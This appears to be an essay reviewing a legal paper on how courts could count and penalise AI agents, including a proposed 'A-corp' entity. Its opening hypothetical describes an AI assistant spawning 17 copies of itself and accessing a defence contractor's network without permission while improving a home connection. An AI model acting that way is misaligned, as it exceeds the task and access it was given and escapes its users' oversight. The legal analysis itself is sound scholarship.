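In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that courts will soon need to count agents. In their opening story, set in 2030, someone lets an AI assistant called Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which work with agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI says the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the Claudes were one agent or 18.

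Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity connects an AI's action to a responsible human, such as its user or developer. *Thick* identity divides AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. Thin identity is enough for holding people liable, and a court could often establish it without deciding how many agents there were. But the humans responsible may be unable to predict or monitor everything their AI systems do, so Arbel and colleagues want the law to penalise the systems directly as well, much as it can punish both an employee and the employer. That requires thick identity, because a penalty that falls on the wrong system won't deter the one that caused the harm.

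In the actor-critic program, a fine that reduces the reward changes the critic's ratings, which change the actor's behaviour. A regulator could therefore treat the program as one agent without knowing that it has two parts. But if the developer had frozen the critic, the fine would change nothing. For deterrence, the right unit is whatever adapts to the penalty, which is close to what the causal test is meant to detect.

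Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", rather than having courts run such tests. Humans would own the A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. Every action taken in its name would need a secure digital certificate linking the action to the owners, which would solve the thin problem. For the thick problem, the proposal relies on incentives. AI managers would avoid sharing control with systems that might waste the A-corp's resources on other goals, and badly organised A-corps would run out of money. The A-corps that survive should therefore behave like single agents with coherent goals.

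With A-corps, the law would create new boundaries instead of having to find existing ones. Arbel and colleagues predict that A-corps would become coherent, but their argument assumes that AI managers can tell which other systems share their goals. Regulators could test the prediction by changing the penalty for some kind of harm and seeing whether an A-corp responds as a single agent would.
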